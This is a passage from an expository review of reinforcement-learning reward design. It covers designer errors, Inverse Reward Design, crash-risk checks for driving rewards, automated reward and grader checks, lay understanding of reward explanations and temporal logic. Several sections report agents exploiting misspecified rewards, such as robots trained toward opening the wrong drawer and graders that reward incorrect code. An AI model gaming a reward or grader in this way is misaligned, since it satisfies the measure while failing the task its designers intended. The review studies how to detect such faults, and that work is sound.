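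The 68% also depends on a generous definition of "clearly better". The threshold was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode, and a discarded function could pass it with any of the three algorithms. Averages of ten noisy runs will sometimes differ by that much by chance. When Booth and colleagues instead required a discarded function to be better by the same margin on the average of all three algorithms, the figure fell to 11 of 24 people (46%), which is still high.

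Some reinforcement learning practitioners advise defining the reward function twice. One version should define the task and be used for evaluation, while the other should be a training setting that designers can adjust along with the algorithm. Designers can then shape the training version freely and still notice when the agent stops doing the task as the evaluation version defines it.

It is hard to say whether error rates would be higher or lower in professional work. Most participants were students, and they had only an hour to design and test a function, whereas working engineers have more time and can test more cases. The bonus was also for the best-performing agents, which gave participants a reason to care more about fast learning than about whether a function was valid in every layout. But Hungry Thirsty is unusually easy to specify. It has four numbers to set and an exact task metric,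 while designers of real systems often struggle to define success at all. The study covers only one toy domain, and Muslimani and colleagues used a version of it when they asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made functions.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers regularly write rewards that work only in the situations they had in mind, one response is to build agents that don't take the reward function literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes agents that treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The paper compares this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

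In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer has never thought about lava, so the reward function contains no penalty for it. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it can drive straight through any lava it meets after deployment.

The method assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. Call the weights that the designer wrote w̃ and the weights that the designer really has in mind w*. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the designer's intended environment. The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

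P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The product w* · φ̃ measures how well that behaviour scores by the designer's real standards, and β measures how competent the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes weights at random, and at high values they almost always write weights that lead to nearly the best behaviour.

The agent then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

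P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is how plausible the weights w* were to begin with. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written. Without Z, weights that give a high score to all behaviour would always look likely. Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

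The intended environment contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z. The agent learns a good deal about dirt and grass from the written reward but nothing about lava, which could be harmless or disastrous as far as it knows. It draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the route whose worst score across the sample is highest, which leads it to avoid the lava.

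In simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava, agents that used this method entered lava in fewer runs than agents that took the reward literally. The same held in a harder version, where the agent had no label for lava and only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The method worked less well when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains. The method also makes the agent avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. And it can't recover the designer's wishes if no weighted sum of the available features expresses them.

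Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, and P23's function fits it well. In the near layout, the function leads to the same behaviour as the task metric, so an agent that knew P23 had such a layout in mind would consider both functions plausible. In a far layout, the two lead to different behaviour, so the agent would have reason to be cautious or to ask.

The method requires the agent to know which environments the designer had in mind. The participants knew that the positions of food and water would vary, so the far layouts were part of their task. But if the agent assumes that P25 was thinking of a far layout, the method fails, because P25's function leads to constant drinking in that layout and the agent would take this as evidence that P25 wanted it. An agent that expected myopic designers could use the same four numbers to reach the better conclusion that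 P25 thought it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes of this kind. They did not test it on people, and in their simpler experiments they chose the written reward at random. Booth and colleagues propose building designers' known errors into the inference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses no model of the designer and instead trains the agent against the set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. That would help with P25's function in the far layout only if the set included rewards under which the agent eats.

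## Can a careful reader find the faults of a reward function on paper?

A reader can often find serious faults by calculating what whole trajectories would earn, before anyone trains an agent. Few practitioners in the survey by Booth and colleagues did this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, included such calculations in a list of eight "sanity checks". They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for information the publications left out.

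| Check | What the reader looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a style of driving rather than its results, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 publications |
| Mismatched preference orderings | Two trajectories that people and the reward function rank differently | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
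| Undesired risk tolerance | A crash risk that people would reject but the returns favour | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that earns it extra reward | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward, such as passenger comfort | No count |
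| Redundant attributes | Terms that overlap, such as a crash penalty and a repair cost | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards that someone adjusted until the agent behaved well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete problem description | Missing details, such as the discount factor or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 publications |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward function, and failure on the others as a warning.

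The reward functions in the review included shaping rewards, which are hints about how to drive, such as bonuses for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. These hints can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, gives the car a reason not to move away from an erratic pedestrian. A fuel cost can also conflict with safety, but people do pay for fuel, so weighting it correctly can make the drive better overall. It isn't always clear whether a reward is a hint, since a reward for keeping to the right is one in some US states but reflects the law in others.

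### Comparing two drives

A reader can look for a mismatched ordering by picking two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculating the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They ignored discounting because each drive has an end. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, but not for the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in that task.

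The table shows their calculation for a reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator. They assumed a 1 km route and a car that reaches 60 km/h and swerves fully into the other lane before it crashes.

| Term in the reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per metre of progress | 500 | 0 |
| +0.05 per km/h of added speed | 3 | 0 |
| −0.00002 × damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | 0 |
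| −2 × share of the car on the pavement | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car in the other lane | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 |

Wrecking the car lowers the reward as much as losing 0.02 mm of progress. The assumed length of the route hardly matters, because a few metres of driving outweigh the crash. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the drive with the crash above the other, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

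The same method can confirm a suspected loophole after training. The reader takes a run in which the agent behaved badly, imagines the same run with only the bad behaviour removed, and calculates which version earns more reward. If the original run does, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

### How much crash risk do the returns allow?

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still favour reckless driving. Take the earlier example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. If the car crashes with probability p, the expected return of driving is

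10(1 − p) − 50p

Driving and parking are equally good when this equals the return for parking:

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, so 60p = 10 and p = 1/6

This probability is called the indifference point in utility theory. At any crash risk below about 17%, driving has the higher expected return, so an agent that maximizes expected return should set off, even at the one-in-ten risk that most people would refuse.

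The separate numbers hide this. A crash costs five times as much as a safe trip earns, which sounds strict until the reader calculates the risk it allows. The general formula is

p = (return for a safe trip − return for parking) / (return for a safe trip − return for a crash)

To lower the limit to one crash in 10,000 trips, a designer would have to set the return for a crash to −99,990. The limit also depends on the return for parking. If the parked car lost 10 points for failing to arrive, the limit would rise from one in six to one in three, even if the return for a crash stayed the same. All three returns are sums over whole drives, so a reader can't find the limit in any single line of the reward function.

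Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points for the two reward functions that had ranked the crash below parking. The first, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The second, for driving through a crowd, had a collision penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed.

| | Crossing an intersection | Driving through a crowd |
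|---|---|---|
| Return for a successful trip | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Return for staying still until time runs out | −1 | −120 |
| Return for a crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Crash risk at the indifference point | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Distance per collision at that risk | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(The article's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula gives −2,342, and so does working backwards from its indifference point.)

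The last row converts the risk to distance per collision so that it can be compared with human driving. At the intersection, a 16.5% risk means about 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. The crash happens halfway through a crossing, which adds half a crossing. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 0.11 km, per collision.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even the strictest, the one for the crowd, rewarded a car more for driving than for staying still when it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

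The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor collisions, and driving a few metres through an intersection or a crowd is more dangerous than driving the same distance on an open road. The figures also depend on how long the motionless car collects penalties. With a limit of 60 seconds instead of 120, the strictest function would require 3.2 km per collision rather than 1.02. But none of these corrections seems likely to account for a 2,000-fold difference.

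Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training. A penalty that suits a beginner is too lenient for a skilled driver, so the definition of the task shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives.

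### Thinking of the right trajectories

These calculations let readers judge outcomes instead of numbers. Most people can say whether they would accept a one-in-six chance of a crash, though few can say whether −50 is the right penalty for one. Knox calls the search for mismatched orderings the most powerful method he knows for finding faults. The search doesn't require running a learning algorithm, so an unlucky training run can't mislead the reader.

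Comparing the rewards for two behaviours would have exposed the fault in the Hungry Thirsty function that participant P23 submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. With the food nine steps away, an agent earns about 0.445 per step by staying at the water and 0.41 by going back and forth to eat. But P23 would have had to think of that layout and calculate both figures. Knox and colleagues checked the reward functions in the driving review themselves, so the review doesn't show how often other readers would find such faults.

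In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe a case that a reader could easily overlook by imagining only clear roads. An obstacle blocks the road, and the penalties for waiting add up until they exceed the penalty for crashing. One of the driving reward functions in the review deducts 0.1 every tenth of a second for up to 50 seconds, and 10 for a collision, which ends the run. A blocked car therefore loses 50 by waiting and little more than 10 by hitting the obstacle at once.

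Abouelazm and colleagues found no other general method for validating reward functions in driving. They consider driving so complex that it is impractical to check by hand that a reward function doesn't encourage undesired behaviour, and they call for an automatic framework.

Even when readers know which trajectories to compare, they may lack the information to calculate the returns. Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 time steps per second for one highway-driving function because its designer couldn't tell them how long a step lasted. The algorithm may also alter the rewards. Knox warns about clipping, which replaces values outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Suppose a designer gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1. If staying parked earns 0, clipping raises the collision probability at which driving and staying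 parked have equal expected returns from about one in a million to one in two.

The judgements can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues turned such comparisons into an alignment score, and they warn that the score can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't match what people really want.

One mismatch shows that a reward function has a fault, but a reader can't rule out faults by checking pairs, however many are ranked correctly. The intersection and crowd functions ranked parking above a guaranteed crash but still allowed far too much risk. An agent in training may also try behaviour that nobody thought to compare.

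### Automating the checks

Software can search more cases than a person can. A model checker, for example, is a program that can explore every possible state of a formal model. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used one on a model of a car turning left at an intersection, with rewards for safety, progress and comfort. One query checked whether the weighted total of these rewards was always zero or less when the car was too close to an obstacle. Such queries took less than 20 seconds each and helped Gu find faulty weights, including some that let accumulated progress outweigh the penalty for unsafe driving.

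An exhaustive search can prove that a particular fault is absent from the model, which hand-picked examples can't do. But someone must still think of the fault and write the query, and the model may leave out things that matter on a real road. The number of states also grows very quickly as the model gets more complex, and Gu tested only this one scenario.

Other methods check the reward function against recorded runs. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) tests whether successful runs earn more reward than failed ones, and passes the results to the language model that writes the reward function. *PROF* (2025) measures how often expert trajectories earn more than other recorded trajectories and versions with added noise. Neither test requires training a new agent for each draft.

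A reward can pass this kind of test and still reinforce a serious fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a neural network that scores robots from camera images. A reader can't add up its terms on paper but can compare the scores it gives to different runs. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance.

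Luo and colleagues then trained simulated robots on these scores. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on a direct measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and had no clear effect on the wrong-drawer rate. Before training, most failed attempts made little progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher, so training on the scores replaced poor attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

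It was therefore more useful to compare opening the wrong drawer with what the robot usually did before training. Luo and colleagues turned this comparison into a check that needs only runs of the initial policy, and its predictions held in all nine of their studies. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more stacking of the wrong object after training. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The check still depends on someone recognizing that stacking the wrong object is a separate kind of failure.

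*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for faults in the automatic graders that reward language models. For example, a grader that runs only the visible tests can reward incorrect code. The paper uses fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly.

Software can also choose which trajectories a person should compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with imagined trajectories, as part of a method for writing reward functions. Language models first propose features, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic and the strictness of a lockdown, with a plausible range for each. The software draws random totals for these features and looks for pairs of trajectories that would be ranked differently under different feature weights, considering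 only weights that fit the person's answers so far. It picks the pair with the largest disagreement, so each answer rules out some of the remaining weights. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

The results were mixed when a language model answered the questions from a realistic description of the goals. The rank correlation with the true reward function was 0.85 for one goal in an insulin-dosing task and about 0 for one goal in a traffic task. When a language model wrote the reward function directly, the correlation was 0.27 for both goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human judges. Many of the imagined trajectories could never happen, and people may find it hard to say which of two impossible outcomes they prefer.

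## What do people without training in AI understand from a reward function?

People without training in AI may also need to judge what an agent will do, for instance when they work beside a robot. Researchers usually show these readers the reward function as a list of weights, a coloured map or a bar chart rather than as code, and then test what they understand. In very small worlds, people can use an accurate explanation to find nearly the best behaviour. They do much worse when predicting an agent's next move in a game or working out which reward function an agent learned from.

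### Ranking weights and choosing a path

Much of this research uses reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as a robot's distance from a laptop. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) used two measures of how well people understood such functions.

Feature ranking compares a person's ordering of the weights with the true one. The researchers break each ordering into pairs, such as "A weighs more than B", and calculate

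FR = (pairs in both orderings) / (pairs in at least one of them)

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B. Both orderings put A above B and A above C, so they share two pairs. They order B and C differently, so together they contain four distinct pairs. The score is 2/4 = 0.5, although the person got two of the three comparisons right.

Best demonstration compares behaviour instead. The person marks the path that they think earns the most, and the researchers calculate

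BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ\*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here ξ (xi) is a path, ξᴴ is the person's choice, ξ\* is the best path and ξ⁻ is the worst. The best path scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

The grid below comes from a sample question in the survey. People had to go from the top left corner to the bottom right in nine squares, which leaves 70 possible paths.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
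|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 (start) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Row 2 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 (goal) |

The worst path goes down the left side to row 4 and then right, for a total of −3. The sample answer printed in the paper runs along the top row and down the right side, for a total of 2. The best path drops to row 2 after two squares and picks up a third +1, for a total of 2.5. The sample answer therefore scores 1 − 0.5/5.5 = 0.91. Choosing a path at random would score 0.49 on average, so a middling score may mean very little.

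A person can get full marks on the ranking question without knowing which squares to avoid, so they could still choose the worst path. The question asks which squares are most important, and the measure compares the size of the weights but ignores their sign, so the +1 and −1 squares share first place in the paper's sample answer.

Even a ranking that included the signs would leave out how large the differences are and how often each reward is available. In Hungry Thirsty, lowering one of the four rewards from 0.5 to 0.3 can change the optimal policy without changing their order. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in the game Ms. Pacman. The agent earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills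 because the maze contains so many of them, but a reader who ranked the rewards correctly would probably expect it to hunt ghosts.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together, also separated the two kinds of understanding, with one component for features and weights and another for behaviour.

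Other researchers measure understanding by how well a person can then teach the agent. In the user study of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrated tasks to a robot arm that had learned only part of what mattered, such as keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. The researchers trained a reward function on each person's demonstrations and scored the resulting behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar score, but its participants chose between pairs of behaviours, with or without an explanation of what the robot was trying to learn. These scores measure something close to practical use, but they also depend on the learning algorithm and on what people already know. For example, the participants who taught the robot arm heard all four goals of the task before they began.

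### More features, more work

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways of explaining a reward function and varied the number of features in it. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood less. Giving them the reward information directly was effective regardless of the number of features, which suggests that lay people can cope with weights. However, people also reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the information.

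Grouping features into broader ones, which the researchers call abstraction, helped people understand reward functions better than every other method except direct information. For example, a household robot might have separate penalties for chipping plates, cracking glasses and scratching tables, which an explanation could combine into one penalty for damage. When the reward function was complex, people given abstractions also reported less work and rated the explanations more favourably.

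Sanneman's thesis extends these experiments to people doing several tasks at once and to teams of agents. It again finds a trade-off between complete information and workload, and adds that a grouping has to suit the task and the person using it. People also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones.

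### How much can an explanation leave out?

The groupings in the 2022 study were made by hand. Sanneman and colleagues then used a method called the information bottleneck to produce groupings automatically, which let them vary detail and accuracy separately. The method looks for the grouping that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

In the grid task, X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is the group the explanation puts it in. I(Y; Z) measures how much you learn about the reward from knowing the group, and I(X; Z) measures how much detail the grouping keeps about individual squares. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A higher β (beta) penalizes detail more, which leads to fewer, larger groups.

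Four squares might have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.0. The explanation gives only the average reward of each group of squares, so a reader's best guess for any square is its group's average. The researchers measure error as the average squared difference between these guesses and the true rewards.

| Grouping | Detail | Averages shown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0 | 0.82 |
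| {1.0, 0.8} and {−0.8, −1.0} | 1 bit | 0.9 and −0.9 | 0.01 |
| {1.0, −1.0} and {0.8, −0.8} | 1 bit | 0 and 0 | 0.82 |
| Each by itself | 2 bits | All four rewards | 0 |

The two middle rows are equally detailed, but only the first helps a reader. Sanneman and colleagues deliberately made poor groupings like the second, for instance by dividing a grid into vertical strips that had little to do with its rewards.

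In the grid study, 51 people took an online survey, and the researchers excluded six for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. Each person saw two 5 × 5 grids, one with rewards that fell steadily with distance from a single square and one with random rewards. Coloured maps divided the squares into one to eight groups. After each map, people ranked the squares, marked the best path and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

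The researchers excluded two of the 47 participants in the colour study. The reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, rising smoothly with the amount of blue in one version and jumping up and down in the other. Participants saw a map of 122 colours and their approximate rewards, then chose a path through a separate grid of coloured samples.

The table shows rank correlations. A negative number in the first two columns means that people understood less as the explanation's error grew.

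| Reward function | Ranking and error | Path and error | Workload and detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | No clear link | 0.24 |
| Colours, jumping rewards | −0.40 | No clear link | 0.18 |

In the grids, accuracy and understanding are strongly linked. A line fitted to the results gives a path score of about 1.0, the maximum, for an explanation without error, and 0.58 at an error of 0.2, near the top of the range tested. So people with no special training could plan almost perfectly from an accurate map. But the planning problem was easy, because every path had nine squares, nothing happened by chance, and nobody could earn more by delaying or going in circles. The task therefore left out most of what makes Hungry Thirsty hard, including the temptation to judge each state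 by itself.

The ranking scores are harder to interpret. The fitted score was only 0.35 even for an explanation without error, and no score in the grid plots reached 0.5. That seems too low for people who could find nearly the best path. The scoring of ties may have kept good answers well below 1, so the scores are better evidence that understanding fell than of how good it was at first.

The missing link in the colour task has at least two possible explanations. Sanneman and colleagues point out that some people found the best path by luck, even when the map contained no useful information. People also had to look up each sample's colour on one chart and then use the result on another, whereas in the grid study the rewards were already in place. That extra step makes the colour task closer to real use, where a person learns what an agent values and then applies it elsewhere.

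More detailed explanations also took more effort. Only one of the four workload correlations (0.53) was clear by itself, but the effect was clear in each study when the researchers combined the two reward functions and allowed for differences between people. In the published version of the paper, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) warn that the relationship may not be linear, because an explanation that leaves out too much could also take a lot of effort.

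They also see some evidence that rewards that change gradually are easier to simplify. The ranking correlations fit this, but the path correlations in the grids go slightly the other way, and the difference between −0.47 and −0.40 is small for a study with 45 people.

### Letting the agent do the adding up

Another approach is to show people the total rewards the agent predicts instead of the rewards for single steps. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. However, about half were engineering students, and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games, so they may have understood these totals better than the general public would.

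The participants watched an agent play a simple game in which it controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and chose what to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw reward bars, a third saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates.

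The reward bars work by splitting the agent's forecast into types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each of the six parts covers one type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or the destruction of a town. A person had 24 bars to compare, six for each of four possible attacks.

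With the reward bars, readers don't have to add up what will happen later, which is the hardest part of reading a reward function. But the bars show the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. This agent expected penalties for hitting its own allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its estimates during training, when some of its random moves hit allies, and it kept them after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars.

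At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions on whether they contained four basic ideas, including that the agent tries to maximize its score and prefers to attack enemies. People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The group that saw both bars and maps scored higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximizes its score, 36 had seen the bars.

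The prediction results were much less encouraging. Each of the four groups did best at some decisions, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At three decisions, people with no explanation did best and people with both explanations did worst. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing.

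The bars did seem to help at three decisions involving enemy tanks. At one of these, 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Many of them expected the agent to attack a tank threatening an ally, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. Most of the people who predicted correctly had seen the bars. None of the six bars was for damaging a tank, which may have helped them work out the agent's strategy.

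People who had seen the bars often made predictions by imagining the next set of bars. The group that saw only the bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than the other groups did. This may explain why a better description of the agent didn't lead to better predictions, since a reader has to consider the state of the game as well as the agent's priorities to predict a move.

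People who saw the bars also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the group shown both bars and maps ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people call up an explanation when they want one.

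Later studies have tested reward bars on the narrower task of identifying what an agent prioritises. Septon and colleagues trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulation and in Ms. Pacman. Reward bars helped people identify these priorities more than a selection of important moments from the agent's behaviour did. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added a view of what would have happened if the driving agent had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual for seven steps. In both of the paper's user studies, people ranked the agent's preferences better with this view and the bars together than with either alone.

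These results fit what Anderson and colleagues found for descriptions. The bars help people name an agent's priorities, but the Ms. Pacman agent that mostly ate the lowest-reward pills shows how much priorities and reward values can differ. Septon and colleagues couldn't derive the correct answers for that game from the reward values, so they watched each agent play several full games to find out what it preferred.

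### Working backwards to the reward function

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, reversed the task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different reward functions and asked 100 people, recruited online in North America and the UK, which goal an agent was pursuing. The four reward functions were

- +1 for each dot eaten
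- +1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- +0.5 for each step survived
- −0.5 for each step survived, so that the agent does best by losing a life quickly

Each person answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. Guessing would give 25% correct.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's reward on each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
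| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecasts are the closest of the four to reading a reward function, and they helped mainly with one goal. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time. To tell those apart, a reader has to know that survival gives a small reward on every step, while dots and ghosts give larger rewards at irregular intervals. This wasn't obvious to the participants, though people who use reward functions at work would probably notice it quickly.

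People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When they saw only a statement of the next action and felt very confident, they were right 20.8% of the time, though this is based on just 48 answers. They rated their understanding of these statements at 3.50 out of 5 and of the videos at 3.56, though accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on such ratings to tell whether an explanation works. Their warning also applies to the favourable ratings for abstractions in the 2022 study, though Sanneman and Shah measured understanding separately.

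A better-run survey might well produce higher scores. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. Half of the participants finished all 16 questions in about 14 minutes or less, so they had little time to learn to read four unfamiliar kinds of explanation.

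### Unfamiliar places and harmful rewards

In the grid study, people planned in the same grid that the explanation described. Nobody learned a reward function in one layout and then predicted behaviour in another, though the experts' functions for Hungry Thirsty often failed when the layout changed. The colour task came closest to testing this, because people had to apply what they had learned to a new grid. In that task, a more accurate explanation didn't clearly lead to better paths. Participants in the strategy game saw new maps throughout, but the rules stayed the same and they had already seen the agent play.

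The studies also provide little evidence on whether lay people would notice that a reward function is dangerous. Feature ranking and best demonstration both treat the given reward function as correct, so if an engineer forgets to include a penalty for driving through lava, a person can get full marks on both measures without thinking of lava. Anderson and colleagues did ask participants when the agent was likely to make a bad choice, but their main results concern descriptions, predictions and workload.

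Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is pursuing a sensible goal, which would make a harmful one easier to miss. The evidence for this bias is weak. When participants had only the next action to go on, they chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and energy pills and ghosts 59 times, although each goal was correct in 100 cases. The low count for losing a life fits the bias, but participants chose energy pills and ghosts even less often, and that is also a sensible way to play.

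Simplified explanations can also mislead, because the error measure is an average. Suppose 99 squares are worth +0.5 and one is worth −1. An explanation that puts them all in one group gives their average reward as 0.485, with an error of 0.02. This explanation is accurate by the grid study's standards, but a reader would conclude from it that the one square to avoid is worth nearly half a point.

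## Are rules written in logic easier to read than rewards?

People may misread reward functions because the numbers are hard to add up and trade off, or because any exact specification of behaviour is hard to read. Studies of temporal logic help distinguish between these explanations. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must hold over time, which engineers use to check software and plan robots' movements. The basic versions have no rewards to add up, since a trajectory either satisfies a formula or breaks it. But people often misread the formulas, including people who have studied the logic.

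### Always, eventually, next, until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) with operators for time. The four main ones are:

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| G x | x always holds |
| F x | x holds at some point, now or later |
| X x | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds at every step before that |

A designer who wants a robot to reach a goal without crossing lava might write

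(¬lava) U goal

The formula means the robot reaches the goal at some point and is not on lava at any step before then. The trajectory "dirt, grass, goal" satisfies the formula, while "dirt, lava, goal" violates it. The trajectory "dirt, goal, lava" also satisfies it, because the formula sets no conditions on what happens after the goal. To keep the robot off lava at every step, the designer would have to add G ¬lava.

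Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits. For example, G[0,30](distance > 1) requires the distance to stay above 1 from step 0 to step 30.

### Does every permitted plan succeed?

Researchers often say that formulas written in logic are easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 publications that made this claim. Only three cited research on people to support their methods, and none tested whether anyone but its own authors could interpret the specifications.

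Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and some from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants saw the starting positions and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

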